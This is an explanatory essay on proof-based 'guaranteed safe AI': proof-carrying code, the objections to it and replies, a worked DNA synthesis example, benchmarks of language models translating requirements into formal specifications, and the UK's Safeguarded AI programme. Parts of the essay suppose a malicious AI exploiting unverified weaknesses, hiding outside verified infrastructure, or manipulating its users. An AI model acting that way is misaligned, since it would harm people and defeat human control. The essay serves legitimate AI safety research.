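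Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI to run as *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Special hardware would run only code with such a proof. Neural networks would help discover knowledge and write programs, but the two expect the finished programs to be mostly ordinary code, because the networks are too messy to verify.

They apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and spreads it with drones. In their scheme, the design software would produce only designs provably safe for people. The chips would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesis machines and drones would operate only with a proof of safety. An attacker would have to get past all of these barriers.

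If control has to be guaranteed, and a guarantee means a proof, then proof is by definition the only way to control AGI, but this doesn't show that AGI can be proven controllable. Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if no proof of safety exists, a malicious AI will very likely find a weakness, but a system may lack a proof only because nobody has written one. Their best examples are much more modest than AGI, such as proving that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. They put these ahead of requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct", which they don't try to formalise.

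### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson mainly objects that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules to reason from. Omohundro replied that physics does have one for everyday purposes, because the standard model of particle physics and general relativity cover everything outside extreme conditions such as black holes. Engineers also have precise models of fluids, materials and circuits. Another participant pointed out that people mostly fit such models to experiments rather than derive them from the fundamental laws. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict how it freezes under pressure.

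In practice, a proof about a robot's brakes starts from measured rules, so errors in those rules carry over to the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly concede in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure.

Dickson also argues that nobody can measure the starting conditions well enough. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, answers that we can bound a system's behaviour without predicting it. For instance, we can use a model to show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Dickson's objection rules out exact forecasts, but many guarantees don't need them. The motion of a double pendulum, for example, is chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting position soon ruins any forecast, but its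 tip never gets further from the pivot than the combined length of its two arms.

Useful bounds on human behaviour are harder to find. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, as the corridor model does for a person who may or may not walk in. A critic with a background in program synthesis asked how anyone could do this for an AI capable of exploiting human psychology. If the set is too small, the guarantee is false. If it includes every reaction anyone might have to a chatbot's message, almost any message could lead to harm, and the verifier would have to reject nearly all of them. Likewise, when people in the corridor model could ignore the light, the only safe robot was one that stayed in the depot.

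Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. For an AI that might manipulate its users, she suggests requiring a proof that its answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which leaves it one bit of influence. This needs no model of the users' psychology, but few useful tasks have exactly one right answer.

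Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone will manage to specify safety properties that matter. Ammann replies that a specification needn't capture everything people value. It can forbid certain states, or just require that a simpler backup controller could still take over and bring the system to safety. The corridor shield is an example, since it checks only whether the robot could still brake in time.

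Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but about powerful general AI when arguing that the work is important. This is a fair criticism of the claim about AGI. Ammann's defence is that many narrow guarantees, for things like power grids and supply chains, could together provide broad coverage and make society harder to attack.

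Side effects are also hard to rule out. Another critic imagined a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown bug. To prove the program harmless, we would need a model of every server it might contact. Omohundro would instead design systems to be verifiable and protect each server with its own proof. This is much more manageable, but it leaves anything unverified exposed, including people. Omohundro agreed that an AI hiding outside the verified infrastructure could be a huge problem, and said that his long-term designs require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure.

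Dickson's remaining point was that nobody had produced proofs comparable to the ones these proposals need. Omohundro took this as some evidence that such proofs are difficult, but he expected AI to change the situation and cited forecasts that it would prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026. The machine-written proofs about everyday software have confirmed his expectation. They don't resolve Dickson's objection about biology, because none of them involves a model of a living thing.

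Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a guarantee has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. The AI's knowledge may also exist only in its weights, in a form no verifier can use.

### A machine that makes DNA

The DNA synthesis machine shows where a formal argument has to rely on measurement. Dickson thought that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would take a molecular simulation of a whole human body. Ammann proposed showing only that none of the virus's proteins can get it through a human cell's outer membrane, since a virus has to enter cells to infect someone. That means modelling each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, in a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius.

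Suppose a customer orders the DNA of a virus with ten proteins, and human cells have 3,000 kinds of surface protein. There are 30,000 pairs to check, and the argument runs as follows:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The machine makes only DNA that passes the check | A proof about its software, plus evidence that nobody has tampered with the hardware |
| This DNA codes for these ten proteins and no others | A calculation using the genetic code, plus experiments on how cells read DNA |
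| The list of 3,000 surface proteins is complete | Measurements of human cells, which differ between people |
| No pair lets the virus in | A proof about a model of how proteins interact, plus experiments showing that the model never misses a real interaction |
| A virus that can't enter human cells can't infect people | Biology |

A proof checker could confirm the calculations, but every row also needs evidence from outside mathematics. The fourth row is probably the weakest, because one missed interaction would be enough to let a dangerous virus through. The specification also omits some dangers, such as viruses that destroy crops and bacteria that make people ill without entering their cells. Yet it is too strict for medicine, because some gene therapies have to enter human cells to work. Ammann acknowledges this drawback, and says her larger plan, to match each dangerous protein with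 an antibody, is too hard for current technology.

Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a more achievable goal, a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Engineers could give it a list of forbidden sequences and prove that it never produces one. The proof doesn't rely on the doubtful biology, but it also doesn't cover a new pathogen that isn't on the list.

### Can language models write the specifications?

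Even when people know what they want, somebody has to express it in a formal language. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck, citing *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark on which language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of plain-English tasks into PDDL, a standard planning language that includes STRIPS. The tasks were simple puzzles about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

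The lower figure is for GPT-4o, which got no examples or extra training. The higher is for Gemma 2 27B, an open model that the researchers had trained on the task. They also tested o1-mini and two smaller versions of Gemma 2. All five models date from 2024, so the range is weak evidence of what language models can do now.

A planner could solve the problem described in 94.4% of GPT-4o's translations, but it was usually the wrong problem. Some errors were matters of convention. The models kept assigning types to objects in puzzles that had no types, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this error.

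Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, tried newer models on 300 of the same problems, again without examples:

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 15.2% |

In 58 of the 300 problems, the English text contradicted the reference answer, which capped the achievable score at 80.7%. Sonnet solved 239 of the other 242. The fault affects half of the benchmark's floor-tile problems, so it must have lowered the 2024 scores too, but not by nearly enough to explain why they were so low.

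On less familiar problems the models do worse. Sonnet solved only 40.4% and 61.6% of the problems on two benchmarks about satisfying constraints, such as scheduling. Vaccarino and colleagues built a repair system that raised these figures to 57.1% and 79.7%. It uses fixed checks to find errors and accepts a change only if the checks then find fewer. When the language models reviewed their own work instead, they introduced errors into 11.8% of the correct specifications. But the repair system can miss a requirement that the model left out, because the incomplete specification still runs normally, and in a safety specification such an omission may be the most dangerous kind of error.

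Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, found a similar gap with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. On planning problems that involve time or quantities, 50% to 73% of its translations passed every automatic check, but at most 7% matched the reference. Some that didn't match may still have been acceptable, since a task can have several correct descriptions. One of the checks was a language model's judgement, which agreed with a person's in only 13 of 24 cases.

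Small studies of engineering requirements are more encouraging. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), language models translated 11 of 15 requirements perfectly or almost perfectly, though the study recommends that people check complex ones. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) reports correct queries for a model checker in three scenarios that combine software and machinery.

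A verifier can't detect a bad translation of a request into a specification, because it has no access to the original request. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper's test set includes 182 faulty Dafny specifications, and the programs pass verification in every case.

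Their tool has one language model translate the specification back into English without seeing the request. A second model then compares the translation with the request. The tool caught 94.5% of the faulty Dafny specifications and 88.4% of the faulty theorem statements in Lean. This is a useful additional check, but it can't detect requirements that people left out of the request.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

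The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, had three parts: tools for writing world models and specifications, machine learning to produce AI that could use them, and applications. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

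In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped choosing a team for the main phase of the machine-learning part. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon exist anyway. He thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be worth funding. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

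ARIA then cancelled the next round of applications to physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and rapid progress had proved this wrong. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

In a revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify critical components and others to attack them.

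The plan also says that as AI takes over the proving, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the funding is for better ways for people to write and audit them. Power grids and medical devices are still planned for later, but the programme ends in late 2027.

The results from physical applications are preliminary. ARIA highlights a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how the chains work and identified promising uses. It is now building and testing systems with industrial partners.

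These events don't clearly support either side. ARIA cancelled most of its work on modelling the physical world before that work could succeed or fail. Its reason for dropping the machine-learning part supports Omohundro, who had expected general progress in AI to make proofs easy to produce. But the programme has moved to cybersecurity, where specifications are easier to write, so for now it does little to settle whether anyone can model biology or human psychology well enough. A verified firewall would be valuable, but its specification can describe packets of data without defining harm or modelling how people behave.
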